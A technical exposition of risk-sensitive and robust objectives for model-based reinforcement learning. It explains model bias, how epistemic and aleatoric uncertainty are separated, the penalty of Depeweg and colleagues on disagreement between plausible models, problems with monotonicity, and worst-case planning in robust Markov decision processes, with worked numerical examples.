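# Risk-sensitive objectives for safe reinforcement learning under model bias

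## Learned models, uncertainty about them, and what safety means here

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that bring high reward. Some methods first learn a model of the environment, which estimates how it responds to each action, and then use that model to plan. The estimate is never exactly right, so a plan can score well in the model but fail in reality because its score depended on a part of the model that was wrong. Researchers call the gap between predicted and real performance model bias. Risk-sensitive objectives are one family of remedies. They change what the agent maximises so that outcomes that depend on poorly known parts of the model count for less or count as bad.

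### States, policies and returns

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state after an action, and a reward function that attaches a number to each step. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, and not on how the agent got there. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action in each state. One run of a policy from start to finish is an episode, and the return of the episode is the sum of its rewards,

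R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less (with γ = 1 the return is the plain sum). Control engineers often prefer to speak of costs, which are negative rewards, and to minimise them.

Since transitions can be random, the same policy can produce different returns on different runs. The standard objective is the expected return, E[R]. García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, call this the risk-neutral criterion because it depends only on the mean of the return distribution, not on its variance.

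An agent can pursue that objective without a model, by trying actions and learning directly from the results. A model-based agent instead fits an estimate of the transition function (and sometimes of the rewards) to its recorded experience, and uses the estimate to test policies in simulation. Each simulated sequence of states and rewards is called a roll-out. Roll-outs need only computation, whereas real episodes take time and can break parts on a robot. The model matters most in offline reinforcement learning, also called batch reinforcement learning, where the agent has a fixed dataset and cannot collect more. There the agent can use a model to score policies that have never been run, but it cannot correct those scores with new experience.

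### Two kinds of uncertainty

More than one model usually fits a small dataset. Deisenroth and Rasmussen (2011) illustrate this in *PILCO* with a handful of observed transitions and several curves that fit them all. The curves agree near the data points but diverge further away. An agent that uses only one of the curves gets essentially arbitrary predictions far from the data, and nothing indicates that these are less reliable than its other predictions.

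The alternative is to keep all the plausible curves. A posterior is the probability distribution over the model's parameters given the data. It assigns high probability to parameters that explain the data well and little to the rest. To predict a policy's return, the agent draws one set of parameters from the posterior, simulates a roll-out with it, repeats this with new draws, and averages the returns. The exact posterior over a neural network's weights is infeasible to compute, so practitioners approximate it, often with an ensemble of models trained on the same data from different starting points. They use the disagreement among these models as a proxy for the posterior's spread.

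Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about the model's parameters. The spread of the posterior represents it, and more data can reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty is the randomness of the environment itself, which remains even when the parameters are known. For example, a thousand throws of a die can show whether it is loaded, but the next throw is still random.

For any policy one can split the variance of the return into these two sources. Write M for a model drawn from the posterior. The law of total variance then gives

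Var(R) = Var_M(E[R | M]) + E_M(Var(R | M)).

The first term measures how much the policy's expected return varies across plausible models. The second is the variance within a model, averaged over models. In *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2018) compute this split for neural networks with an approximate posterior over their weights, first checking on toy problems that the two parts behave as expected. In one problem, they drew 750 data points clustered around three input values, with noise that varied with the input. Their estimate of epistemic uncertainty rose where data were sparse. Total uncertainty did not identify those regions because it also included the noise.

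Epistemic uncertainty also depends on more than the number of nearby data points. In a second test, a simulated agent that crossed one edge of the system reappeared at the opposite side. The epistemic estimate peaked near that edge, not where data were scarcest. The dynamics near the edge are harder to learn, so the same number of observations reduces the uncertainty less.

### Why optimisation finds the errors

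Even small, unbiased errors in a learned model can do significant damage, because the agent picks the policy with the highest predicted return, which favours policies whose returns the model overestimates. The errors would tend to cancel out if the agent picked its policy at random.

Suppose that ten policies all have a true expected return of 10, and that the model's prediction for each has an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation 2. Each prediction is right on average, but the highest of the ten averages about 13.1, so an agent that chooses the policy with the highest prediction gets about 3.1 less than predicted on average. With a thousand such policies, the highest prediction averages about 16.5, even though the model is just as accurate and the true expected return is still 10.

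Real policy search differs from this toy case in two ways, with opposite effects. Similar policies share their errors, so a thousand candidates are equivalent to fewer than a thousand independent draws. But errors are also larger where data are thin, so the overrated policies that the search selects tend to come from those regions. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Rigter, 2022) describes how, in the offline setting, naive optimisation inside a learned model yields a policy that exploits areas which the dataset does not cover and where the model is inaccurate. Underrating policies also does harm, through lost opportunities, but the agent doesn't try those policies, so the errors go undetected.

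### PILCO, and what averaging leaves undone

PILCO, short for "probabilistic inference for learning control", is the best-known early method that reduces model bias by averaging over model uncertainty. Its model is a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over whole functions, which gives for any state and action a mean prediction and a variance that grows with distance from the data. The method begins with random control signals and records what happens. It then fits the Gaussian process, predicts the distribution of the state step by step under the current policy, and adds up the expected costs,

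J(π) = E[c(x₀)] + E[c(x₁)] + … + E[c(x_T)],

where c(x_t) is the cost of the state at time t, and where the expectation covers the uncertainty about the model as well as the uncertainty about the state. Gradients of J tell it how to adjust the policy. Once the adjustments have converged, it runs the new policy once on the real system, adds the data and starts again. Deisenroth and Rasmussen credit the idea of averaging over plausible models to earlier work by Schneider (1997) and by Bagnell and Schneider (2001); what they added was a way to do it without sampling and without restricting the agent to a finite list of models.

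The method worked very well for its time, learning to swing up and balance a pendulum hanging from a real cart after 17.5 seconds of total experience. Deisenroth, Fox and Rasmussen (2015), in *Gaussian Processes for Data-Efficient Learning in Robotics and Control*, then tested whether the model's variance mattered on a simulated version of the task. Learning succeeded in 94.52% of cases with the full Gaussian process and in 0% when they kept only its mean prediction.

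That is strong evidence that a learner with little data needs some way to account for its own uncertainty, but weaker evidence that agents exploit model errors, because the failure had another cause. Random controls almost never bring the pendulum near the upright position, so the mean-only model had to extrapolate. Its predicted trajectories were arbitrary and went nowhere near the target, the gradients vanished, and the agent got stuck before it could exploit any model errors. In a second comparison on the same task, an approximation that tends to understate the variance lowered the success rate from about 95% to about 83%, again largely because the search got stuck in local optima.

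PILCO also treats model uncertainty as if it were fresh noise at every time step. This matters for safety because a wrong estimate of friction, for example, is wrong in the same direction at every step. Over 100 steps with an error of size s at each, independent errors typically total 10s, while identical errors total 100s. Deisenroth and Rasmussen acknowledge that this shortcut can understate model uncertainty, but they add that another of their approximations usually errs on the cautious side and that their simulated predictions were usually not overconfident. Depeweg and colleagues avoid the problem by drawing one set of weights and keeping it for the whole roll-out.

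Even done properly, averaging is risk-neutral. Eriksson and Dimitrakakis (2019), in *Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, write the objective for an agent with a belief ξ, a probability distribution over possible decision processes μ, as

maximise over π: ∫ E[R | π, μ] dξ(μ).

When an objective uses only the mean return over plausible models, a policy that does very well in most of them and disastrously in a few can score as high as, or higher than, one that does decently in all of them.

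In PILCO, uncertainty can raise or lower the expected cost because of the cost function's shape. The cost is 0 at the target and levels off at 1 far away. Take a predicted state three widths of the cost function from the target, in one dimension. If the prediction is certain, the expected cost is 0.99. If it has a standard deviation of two widths, the expected cost falls to 0.82, because the state may turn out to lie near the target after all. Far from the target, the method therefore favours the states it can predict least certainly, which Deisenroth and colleagues welcome as automatic exploration. At the target, the preference reverses, because the same spread raises the expected cost from 0 to 0.55. This property is convenient for a learner on a laboratory bench, but it does not amount to caution.

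Averaging over an exact posterior would correct the systematic overrating described above, because the posterior would already have pulled overly optimistic predictions from thin data back towards the agent's prior beliefs. The posteriors that people can compute are approximations, so averaging over them corrects the overrating only partly at best. Depeweg and colleagues trained policies for a simulated industrial plant on data recorded by a fairly repetitive controller, which left large parts of the state space unexplored. The policy that minimised average cost over the approximate posterior, with no penalty for risk, had high model bias and high real cost. In the roll-outs they plot from one starting state, predicted and real costs diverge after about step 20.

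### Which sense of safety

"Safe reinforcement learning" covers several projects. García and Fernández define it as learning policies that maximise expected return in problems where it is important to "ensure reasonable system performance and/or respect safety constraints" during learning, deployment or both. They divide the literature into methods that change the objective and methods that keep the objective but change how the agent explores.

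The survey's first branch has four groups. Worst-case criteria score a policy by the worst return it could get. Risk-sensitive criteria subtract a penalty from the expected return, as in E[R] − βω, where ω measures risk and β is its weight. Constrained criteria maximise E[R] subject to explicit limits. The fourth group borrows measures from finance, including some that depend only on the bad tail of the returns, such as conditional value at risk (CVaR). Within the worst-case group, the survey separates the environment's inherent randomness from uncertainty about its parameters, which is the aleatoric and epistemic distinction under other names.

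For model bias, safety means that the agent should not perform unexpectedly badly because its model was wrong, which is narrower than the survey's definition. Methods for this kind of safety belong to the first branch, among those that address parameter uncertainty, and most are worst-case or risk-sensitive.

Explicit constraints suit cases where someone can write down in advance what the agent must not do. The survey's most practical example is a tax-collection system at the New York State Department of Taxation and Finance, whose constraints came from the law, the business and the available resources. A constraint does not by itself protect against a bad model, because a policy can respect every limit in simulation but break them in reality. To guard against this, one can require the limits to hold across all plausible models.

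Safe exploration means limiting damage during learning. An agent that learns to hover a helicopter by trying random actions will crash it, perhaps many times, before it has a good policy. García and Fernández argue that no agent can wholly avoid such accidents in a risky environment without outside knowledge, such as demonstrations or a teacher's advice, because it would have to visit a dangerous state to find out that the state is dangerous. Most methods that change the objective aim for a final policy that is safe to deploy and do not try to prevent damage during learning.

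This narrower sense is limited because it takes the reward function as given, so it misses harm that doesn't reduce the reward. A policy can also be harmful even if its return varies little. The survey repeats a grid-world example in which some squares are error states that end the episode without reward. A policy that heads straight for them has no higher variance of return than one that heads for the goal. García and Fernández take this as a reason to look for measures of risk that carry over between tasks. One of their candidates is how well the agent knows the state it is in, which is similar to epistemic uncertainty.

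### Three policies, two models

A small example is enough to compare the objectives. Suppose the agent's data leave two possible models, a good one with probability 0.9 and a bad one with probability 0.1, and the agent must choose among three policies. Policy A always returns 10. Policy B returns 14 if the good model is true and −6 if the bad one is. Policy C returns 14 with probability 0.9 and −6 with probability 0.1 in every episode, whichever model is true.

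| Policy | Good model (0.9) | Bad model (0.1) | Mean, one episode | Standard deviation, one episode | Total over 100 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 1000 |
| B | 14 | −6 | 12 | 6 | 1400, or −600 with probability 0.1 |
| C | 14 or −6 by chance | 14 or −6 by chance | 12 | 6 | about 1200, standard deviation 60 |

An agent that plans with the single most probable model predicts 14 for B, 12 for C and 10 for A, so it chooses B. If the bad model is true, its prediction for B is off by 20. An agent that averages over both models lowers its prediction for B to 12, which removes part of the optimism but leaves B and C tied, with A last. B and C also have the same distribution of returns for a single episode, so its standard deviation, which is 6 for both, cannot break the tie.

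In the decomposition above, B's variance of 36 is entirely epistemic, while C's is entirely aleatoric. If the agent keeps the same policy for 100 episodes, C's good and bad episodes mostly cancel, as Rigter notes of aleatoric risk in general. C's total is about 1200, with a standard deviation of 60, and the chance that it ends below A's 1000 is under one in a thousand. B's outcomes don't cancel because the same model is true in every episode, so its total is 1400 with probability 0.9 and −600 with probability 0.1. An agent that simulated B by drawing a new model for each episode would mistake B for C, which is the same kind of error as PILCO's shortcut.

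The comparison holds only over many episodes. Rigter's motivating example is a patient choosing between an aggressive treatment and a gentler one. The patient goes through treatment once, and for a single episode the gambles in B and C are equally bad. They still differ in that data can remove the risk in B, because a single trial shows which model is true, but cannot make the outcomes in C less variable.

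## Model bias and the penalty on disagreement between plausible models

An agent that averages over both models cannot choose between B and C, because they differ only in how much the models disagree. The models disagree by 20 about B's expected return and agree exactly about C's. In *Uncertainty Decomposition in Bayesian Neural Networks with Latent Variables*, Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017) turned such disagreement into a penalty derived from a formal definition of model bias, which they extended in their 2018 paper. Both papers deal with offline learning. They use costs and the formulas below use rewards, which only reverses the signs.

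### The gap at each step

Take an episode of T steps with rewards r₁ to r_T and no discounting. For a given policy and starting state, E_true[r_t] is the average reward at step t in the real environment. E[r_t | M] is the average reward at that step if model M is true. Averaging this over the posterior gives E[r_t], the agent's prediction. In the 2017 paper, Depeweg and colleagues define the model bias of a policy π as

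b(π) = Σ_t |E_true[r_t] − E[r_t]|.

Each term compares two averages, so chance variation between episodes does not affect it. The absolute values stop the gaps from cancelling, so a model that overestimates one step and underestimates the next by the same amount counts as biased, even though it gets the return right. Depeweg and colleagues prefer this stricter definition because a model can diverge from reality and still predict roughly the right total.

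A drawback of this strictness is that the bias can be large even when the return is certain. Suppose a reward of 10 is certain to arrive, but the plausible models are evenly split on whether it comes at step 1 or step 2. The agent predicts 5 at each step and is wrong by 5 both times, so the bias is 10.

### From an unknown gap to a penalty

The agent cannot compute b(π) because it doesn't know the real environment. Depeweg and colleagues get round this by assuming that the true parameters are drawn from the posterior, which means that the real environment is one of the plausible models and that the posterior gives each one the correct probability.

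Under that assumption, E_true[r_t] can be replaced by E[r_t | M] with M drawn at random. The prediction E[r_t] is the mean of this quantity, so the gap at step t is the distance of a random quantity from its own mean. The average size of such a distance never exceeds the standard deviation. Adding up the steps gives

expected b(π) ≤ Σ_t SD_M(E[r_t | M]),

where SD_M is the standard deviation across models drawn from the posterior. Nothing on the right-hand side is unknown. The agent can estimate it by sampling models and simulating the policy in each.

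Policy B shows how loose the bound can be. If a whole episode counts as one step, the agent predicts 12. This is off by 2 if the good model is true and by 18 if the bad one is, so the expected gap is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 18 = 3.6, while the standard deviation is 6. In the 2018 paper, Depeweg and colleagues square the gaps instead of taking absolute values, and the inequality becomes an equality because the expected squared gap is the variance across models. For B that is 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 324 = 36. For C both versions give zero.

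The derivation assumes an exact posterior, and averaging over an exact posterior already corrects the optimism that the penalty is meant to counter. The derivation therefore shows what the penalty measures when the posterior is right, but experiments are needed to tell whether the penalty also helps when the posterior is wrong.

### One weight for ignorance, another for noise

Adding the bound to the usual objective gives the 2017 criterion. The agent maximises

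E[R] − β Σ_t SD_M(E[r_t | M]),

where the risk weight β sets how much average return it will give up to avoid one unit of disagreement. The standard risk-sensitive objective, E[R] − β SD(R), looks similar, but its deviation mixes the disagreement between models with the noise inside each of them. The law of total variance, applied to each step's reward instead of the whole return, separates the two. In 2018 Depeweg and colleagues gave the epistemic and the aleatoric part separate weights:

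J(π) = E[R] − Σ_t √( β² Var_M(E[r_t | M]) + γ² E_M(Var(r_t | M)) ).

Here γ is the weight on aleatoric risk, not the discount factor. With γ = 0 the formula reduces to the 2017 criterion. With β = 0 it penalises only noise, and with β = γ it penalises the ordinary standard deviation of each step's reward.

The two parts interact because they are under the same square root. Suppose the models disagree about a step's reward with a standard deviation of 3, and a change of policy would raise this to 4. With β = 1 and γ = 0, the change increases the penalty by 1. If the step also has noise with a standard deviation of 40 and γ = 1, the same change increases the penalty only from 40.11 to 40.20. An agent that penalises total deviation therefore hardly responds to model uncertainty in a noisy environment.

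The criterion also sums the deviations at each step instead of taking the deviation of the whole return. This sum is never smaller than the deviation of the return, so a policy with low risk at every step has low risk overall. But a policy can have low risk overall and still have high risk at individual steps, as in the case of the reward with the uncertain arrival time.

Applied to the three policies, with an episode as a single step, the settings give these scores:

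| Policy | Disagreement only (γ = 0) | Noise only (β = 0) | Total deviation (β = γ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| B | 12 − 6β | 12 | 12 − 6β |
| C | 12 | 12 − 6γ | 12 − 6β |

When the penalty on disagreement is the only penalty, any positive β breaks the tie in favour of C. If C is unavailable, the agent prefers B to A when β is below 1/3 and A to B when it is above 1/3.

The penalty on total deviation cannot distinguish B from C at any weight. When β exceeds 1/3, the agent chooses A over both, and its total return over 100 episodes is about 200 lower than with C. A positive γ is still reasonable for a one-off decision such as the patient's.

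### Estimating disagreement from roll-outs

Neither variance has a simple formula for a neural network, so the agent estimates both by simulation. It draws K models from the approximate posterior and simulates N roll-outs in each, keeping the model fixed throughout each roll-out while the noise varies. The rewards at each time step form a table with K rows and N columns. The table's average estimates E[r_t]. The average of a row estimates the expected reward under one model, so the standard deviation of the K row averages estimates the epistemic term. The variance within a row, averaged over rows, estimates the aleatoric term. If the model, the policy and the reward function are differentiable, the agent can improve the policy by following the gradient of the resulting score.

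A row average over N roll-outs still contains some luck. Its variance across rows is, on average,

Var_M(E[r_t | M]) + E_M(Var(r_t | M)) / N,

so a fraction 1/N of the noise leaks into the epistemic term. Policy C has no epistemic risk, but its noise variance of 36 with N = 25 produces a spurious variance of 1.44, or a standard deviation of 1.2. The agent scores C at about 12 − 1.2β instead of 12, and A overtakes it at β = 5/3, which should never happen.

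Under the two-weight criterion, an estimate with γ = 0 and N = 25 behaves like one with γ = β/5. At β = 5, a penalty meant only for disagreement therefore also penalizes noise with a weight of 1. Halving the spurious deviation takes four times as many roll-outs. The agent can instead subtract the estimated noise variance, divided by N, from the variance of the row averages, which takes less computation. If the difference is negative, as it can be in small samples, the agent has to set it to zero. The estimators in both papers omit this correction.

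### The industrial plant and the wind turbine

Both papers test the criterion on the industrial benchmark, a public simulator with properties of real industrial systems. A policy changes three control variables called velocity, gain and shift. On a scale of 0 to 100, the controller that produced the data pushed velocity and gain back, on average, whenever they left the range from 40 to 60, and otherwise changed them randomly. Depeweg and colleagues trained a Bayesian neural network on 30,000 recorded transitions. They then trained policies over a horizon of 100 steps, with 50 sampled models and 25 roll-outs per model, for values of β from 0 to 5.

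They measured each policy's average cost and model bias in the true simulator. One baseline ignored risk, and the other penalised the total standard deviation of each step's cost. As β increased, model bias fell and average cost rose. Penalising disagreement between the models gave better trade-offs between bias and cost than penalising total standard deviation.

In their 2018 paper, Depeweg and colleagues varied both weights on the same benchmark and found the best trade-off at γ = 0. Adding a noise penalty made performance worse. They also tried a baseline without a posterior, which used a deterministic network and measured risk as the distance from each simulated state to the nearest recorded data (summarised by cluster centres to save computation). It showed the same pattern with a worse trade-off. This is only mild support for preferring disagreement to distance as a measure of ignorance,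 because the baseline changed the model as well as the risk measure.

In simulations from a single starting state with β = 4 and γ = 0, the predicted and real average costs stayed close together, and the real cost was lower than that of the policy that ignored risk. With β = 0 and γ = 4, the model bias was slightly higher, but individual episodes varied less.

So the penalty lowered the real cost in this comparison, although Depeweg and colleagues also report that cost increases with β. Both can be true if a moderate penalty keeps the policy out of regions where the model is badly wrong, but a heavier one also rules out good actions.

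The goal in the wind-turbine experiment was to maximise energy output. The data were about 5,000 transitions from a modified version of a widely used turbine simulator, recorded under a controller that barely departed from the neutral action. This time, the best trade-offs between cost and model bias came from policies with γ = 7.5, a heavy penalty on noise. Depeweg and colleagues explain that the noisy regions are those where turbulence strongly affects the average cost, so a policy that avoids noise also does better on average.

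Another explanation is possible. They expected the influence of the actions to be very hard to learn from so few data, and a model that cannot learn an effect may treat it as noise. In that case, the noise penalty partly reduced model uncertainty that had been counted as noise. The experiment doesn't distinguish between the two explanations. How cleanly noise and model uncertainty separate depends on the inference method used to approximate the posterior.

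Both papers present these results as curves of real cost against model bias, which support a ranking of the methods but do not quantify the advantage. Choosing γ is also difficult in practice. The best value was 0 on one system and 7.5 on the other, and Depeweg and colleagues could identify it because they had the true simulators, which an engineer with only a batch of records does not have.

### When good surprises count against a policy

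A standard deviation penalty treats returns above the mean the same as returns below it. For example, suppose an agent must choose between a sure return of 10 and a policy that returns 110 under models with a combined probability of 0.1 and 10 under the rest. The second policy has a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 30, so at β = 1 its score is 20 − 30 = −10. The agent therefore chooses the sure return, even though the second policy never returns less under any of these models.

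A smaller β doesn't solve the problem, because the agent rejects this gamble whenever β exceeds 1/3, the same threshold above which it prefers A to B. No value of β makes the agent reject B, which may lose 6, and still accept a gamble that cannot lose.

The same thing happens with other numbers. If one policy always returns 10 and another returns 10 plus a bonus that arrives with probability p, the agent rejects the second whenever β is greater than √(p/(1 − p)), however large the bonus is. For any positive β, this happens when p is small enough.

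The literature on risk measures calls the missing property monotonicity, which means that an option at least as good in every outcome should never rank lower. *Monotonic mean-deviation risk measures* (2023) notes that the mean combined with a standard deviation lacks this property for any positive weight. The mean combined with variance lacks it too. *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?* (2017) gives an example in costs, where the mean-plus-variance score is 3.75 for one policy and 3.4375 for another. The robot picks the second policy because its score is lower, although its cost is never lower than the first policy's and is sometimes higher.

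Measures of downside risk avoid this by counting only unfavourable deviations, a distinction that *A Natural Actor-Critic Algorithm with Downside Risk Constraints* (2020) draws for reinforcement learning. The semideviation, for example, is computed like the standard deviation, except that returns above the mean count as zero deviation. For B it is √(0.1 × 18²) = 5.7, and for the harmless gamble √(0.9 × 10²) = 9.5. At β = 1, B scores 6.3 and the gamble 10.5, so an agent that could instead take a sure 10 rejects B and accepts the gamble, as it should. *Risk-averse autonomous systems* (2021), a survey of risk-averse control, lists the mean combined with a semideviation as a coherent risk measure if the weight is at most 1. All coherent risk measures satisfy monotonicity.

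This objection matters when the posterior over a policy's expected return is asymmetric, for example when most models predict that an action does nothing and a few predict a large benefit. If the posterior is symmetric around its mean, the semideviation is the standard deviation divided by √2, and switching to it only rescales β.

The objection also applies more to the definition of model bias than to the penalty. The definition takes absolute gaps, so a policy that does better than predicted is as biased as one that does worse by the same amount. That may suit someone who wants reliable forecasts, but someone who wants to prevent harm has no reason to penalize a policy for doing better than predicted.

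### Predictable but bad

In the 2017 paper, Depeweg and colleagues call a policy safe if, on average, its performance stays close to what was predicted during training. Such a policy need not be safe by García and Fernández's definition, because it can be predictably bad. For example, a policy that crashes the plant in every plausible model has no model bias. Only the E[R] term penalizes it, and only if the crash lowers the reward.

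A large β weakens even this protection. At β = 5, the top of the range in the industrial experiment, B scores 12 − 30 = −18. The agent would therefore prefer a policy that returns −17 under every model to B, which probably returns 14 and never returns less than −6. Monotonicity fails again, and here the penalty leads the agent towards a certain loss.

The penalty can also fail when its weight is not extreme. Wang (2026), in *Learning from World Feedback*, found that penalising disagreement raised a simulated robot's collision rate from 26% to 34%, because it steered the robot towards predictable but unsafe regions.

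Finally, the criterion with γ = 0 adds no penalty for accidents that the models agree about. Policy C returns −6 in one episode out of ten, and both models predict this correctly. An engineer who cannot accept a single bad episode needs the noise term, or an explicit constraint, in addition to the penalty on disagreement.

### The variance of values

Simulating 1,250 roll-outs from every starting state takes a lot of computation and covers only a fixed horizon. Later work estimates the disagreement recursively, the way reinforcement learning usually computes expected returns. The value of a state is the expected discounted return from that state under a given policy. The Bellman equation expresses it as the immediate reward plus the discounted average value of the next state. A state can have a different value under each plausible model, and the variance of these values across the posterior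 is the epistemic variance of the value.

Luis, Bottero and colleagues (2023), in *Model-Based Epistemic Variance of Values for Risk-Aware Policy Optimization*, derived a recursion for this variance:

U(s) = γ² u(s) + γ² Σ_s′ p̄(s′ | s) U(s′).

Here γ is again the discount factor, U(s) is the epistemic variance of the value of state s, and p̄ gives the probabilities of the next state averaged over the policy's actions and the posterior. The current step contributes u(s), which is the variance of the next state's mean value under p̄ minus the average, over models, of the variance of the next state's value within each model.

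An earlier equation by Zhou and colleagues (2020) has the same form but a larger local term, so it yields only an upper bound. Suppose, for example, that a policy leads to one of two rooms with known and equal probability, and that the rooms' values are independent across models, with the same mean and a variance of 25 each. With no discounting, the value of the starting state is the average of the two, and its variance is 12.5. The older equation gives 25, while the newer one includes a local term of −12.5 and gives the correct variance. In a toy example, Luis and colleagues calculate a true variance of 15.7, while the older bound is 21.3, about 36% too high. The bound is exact when the environment and the policy are both deterministic.

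The result is exact only if the posterior treats the transitions from each state and action as independent of all the others, and no episode visits a state twice. Luis and colleagues call the second assumption non-restrictive because adding a clock to the state makes a later visit count as a new state. But if the environment's rules stay the same over time, both visits share the same unknown transition probabilities, and treating them as independent is the same shortcut PILCO takes. An unknown friction coefficient violates the independence assumption more directly because it affects the transitions from every state.

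For continuous control, Luis and colleagues built QU-SAC, an algorithm that maximises the mean value plus λ times the value's estimated standard deviation. A negative λ makes the agent cautious, and a positive one makes it explore where the value is uncertain. QU-SAC trains an ensemble of models and a separate value estimator, or critic, for each, using only that model's roll-outs. If one model has a wrong friction estimate, the error therefore persists along the whole roll-out and shows up as a difference between critics.

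However, the algorithm does not use the exact recursion. Even the simpler local term of the older equation was only around 0.001 in many environments, so a network could hardly learn from it. Luis and colleagues replaced this term with the variance among the critics, which again gives an upper bound.

They tested the cautious version on 12 datasets from D4RL, a standard collection for offline learning. Scores are scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and an expert gets 100. QU-SAC averaged 70.2, and their own version of MOPO, an algorithm that subtracts a penalty from the reward at each step, averaged 66.8. The best competitor, CBOP, averaged 79.3.

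The 70.2 average came from a version that also used the lower of two critics' estimates for each model, a common way to reduce overestimation. Without this step the average was 70.4, so the penalty on disagreement was enough by itself on these tasks. Results varied a lot between training runs on some datasets, with a standard deviation of 25.6 points in one case. The scores show that the penalty yields competent policies, but they don't measure its effect on model bias, which would require comparing predicted with real performance.

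To reduce the computation needed to estimate uncertainty, Zanger, Weltevrede and Oren (2025), in *Universal Value-Function Uncertainties*, replace the ensemble with a single network trained to match a fixed, randomly initialised one. Its squared prediction error serves as the uncertainty estimate. They prove that for infinitely wide networks this error equals the variance of an ensemble of independent value functions. In experiments on offline learning with several tasks, the method performed as well as large ensembles. Because of the equivalence, any weakness of ensemble variance as a measure of risk also applies to this estimate.

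Ignorance is still hard to separate from noise when an ensemble consists of critics instead of models. *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that ensembles often conflate the two, and replaces the minimum over an ensemble with sets of plausible values. Zhang, Zheng and Zhang (2026), in *Robust-Ensemble Soft Actor-Critic (RE-SAC)*, cite the 2018 decomposition as motivation but state that neither their theory nor their experiments show that the variance of their critics is purely epistemic.

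Their experiments also show that an unsuitable deduction can distort value estimates and lower reward. In a simulated bus network with random passenger arrivals and travel speeds, they compared agents that learned from the minimum of ten critics with agents that learned from the mean. The minimum is the mean minus a deduction that depends on how far the critics disagree. Switching to the mean moved the average error of the value estimates from −673 to +16 and raised the reward in all three training runs. Three runs are few, and the result doesn't carry over directly to learning from fixed data because the agents could keep interacting with the simulator.

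Other authors keep the posterior but replace the standard deviation. Wang, Lin and Zhou (2025), in *Bayesian Risk-Sensitive Policy Optimization For MDPs With General Loss Functions*, apply a coherent risk measure to the loss across the posterior, which rules out preferring a sure 10 to a gamble that pays at least 10. The resulting objective usually has no Bellman equation, so they improve the policy by gradient steps and prove that the method converges. *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) identifies which risk measures over uncertain transitions allow step-by-step planning, and recommends robust or optimistic formulations to those who want to keep it.

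## Planning for the worst plausible model

Robust planning doesn't ask how probable each plausible model is. The agent decides which transition functions it regards as possible, given its data, and rates each policy by its expected return under the worst of them:

maximise over π: min over P in 𝒫 of E[R | π, P].

Here P is a transition function, and the uncertainty set 𝒫 contains every transition function regarded as possible. A robust Markov decision process has such a set in place of a single transition function. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, traces the idea to 1973.

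The objective addresses model bias because, if the set contains the real transition function, every policy's real expected return is at least as high as its worst-case score. This includes the policy chosen for having the highest score. Ordinary predictions become inaccurate when they are used to choose a policy this way, as in the example of the ten equally good policies. If there is a 95% probability that the set contains the real transition function, there is at least a 95% probability that the chosen policy's expected return is no lower than its worst-case score.

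### One step against an adversary

The calculation is usually described as a game in which the agent chooses a policy and an imaginary adversary chooses the transition function under which that policy performs worst.

Suppose an action leads to one of three next states with values of 10, 5 and 0, and the estimated probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The expected value is 7 + 1 + 0 = 8. If the adversary may move 0.2 of the probability, it moves that amount from the best state to the worst. The probabilities become 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, and the expected value falls to 6. The agent then uses 6 instead of 8 when it compares this action with others.

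Doing this in every state gives the robust Bellman equation,

v(s) = max over a, min over p in 𝒫(s,a), of Σ_s′ p(s′) [r(s,a,s′) + γ v(s′)],

where v(s) is the highest worst-case value the agent can secure from state s, and 𝒫(s,a) is the set of next-state distributions that the adversary may choose from after action a. To solve it, the agent starts with arbitrary values and applies the right-hand side again and again. Each sweep multiplies the largest remaining error by the discount factor γ or less.

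Bagnell, Ng and Schneider (2001) gave this recursion without a proof in *Solving Uncertain Markov Decision Problems*. Nilim and El Ghaoui proved it in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, whose journal version is *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices* (2005). Iyengar reached similar results around the same time in *Robust Dynamic Programming* (2005), starting from economists' work on uncertain priors. Nilim and El Ghaoui also proved that it makes no difference whether the agent or the adversary moves first, and that for well-chosen sets the computation takes only slightly longer than ordinary planning.

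The equation lets the adversary choose new transition probabilities at every step, although the real ones are usually fixed. Nilim and El Ghaoui assume fixed probabilities when they build the set, because that makes the statistics much easier, but let the adversary vary them during planning, because the problem with a fixed choice seems hard to solve. This extra freedom can lower a policy's score but never raise it. With discounting and an infinite horizon, it changes nothing, because the adversary's best choice in a state is the same on every visit. Unlike the step-by-step noise in PILCO, the adversary's choices never cancel out.

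In some problems, the transition probabilities really do change between visits to the same state. Bagnell and colleagues apply the method to "nearly Markovian" problems, where the next state depends slightly on the past as well as on the current state, for instance because a coarse sensor reports different situations as the same state. In these problems, the worst case gives a lower bound on performance.

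### From counts to a set

The 0.2 in the example was arbitrary. In practice it should depend on how much data the agent has. Suppose it has taken the action 100 times and has counted 70 transitions to the best state, 20 to the middle one and 10 to the worst. Nilim and El Ghaoui keep every distribution p that explains these counts well enough, which means that

Σ_j f_j log(f_j / p_j) ≤ ρ,

where f_j is the observed frequency of next state j. The left-hand side is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions that is zero when they are equal. The radius ρ comes from the confidence level. A standard large-sample approximation sets it to c/(2n), where n is the number of observations and c is 5.99 for three next states and 95% confidence.

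With 100 observations, ρ is 0.03, and the worst distribution in the set is about 0.595, 0.229 and 0.176, which gives a value of 7.1 instead of 8. With 1,000 observations in the same proportions, the value is 7.7. If the agent has never tried the action, the set contains every distribution, so the adversary can send the agent to the worst state with certainty, and the value is 0. A robust agent therefore tends to stay with actions that its data cover.

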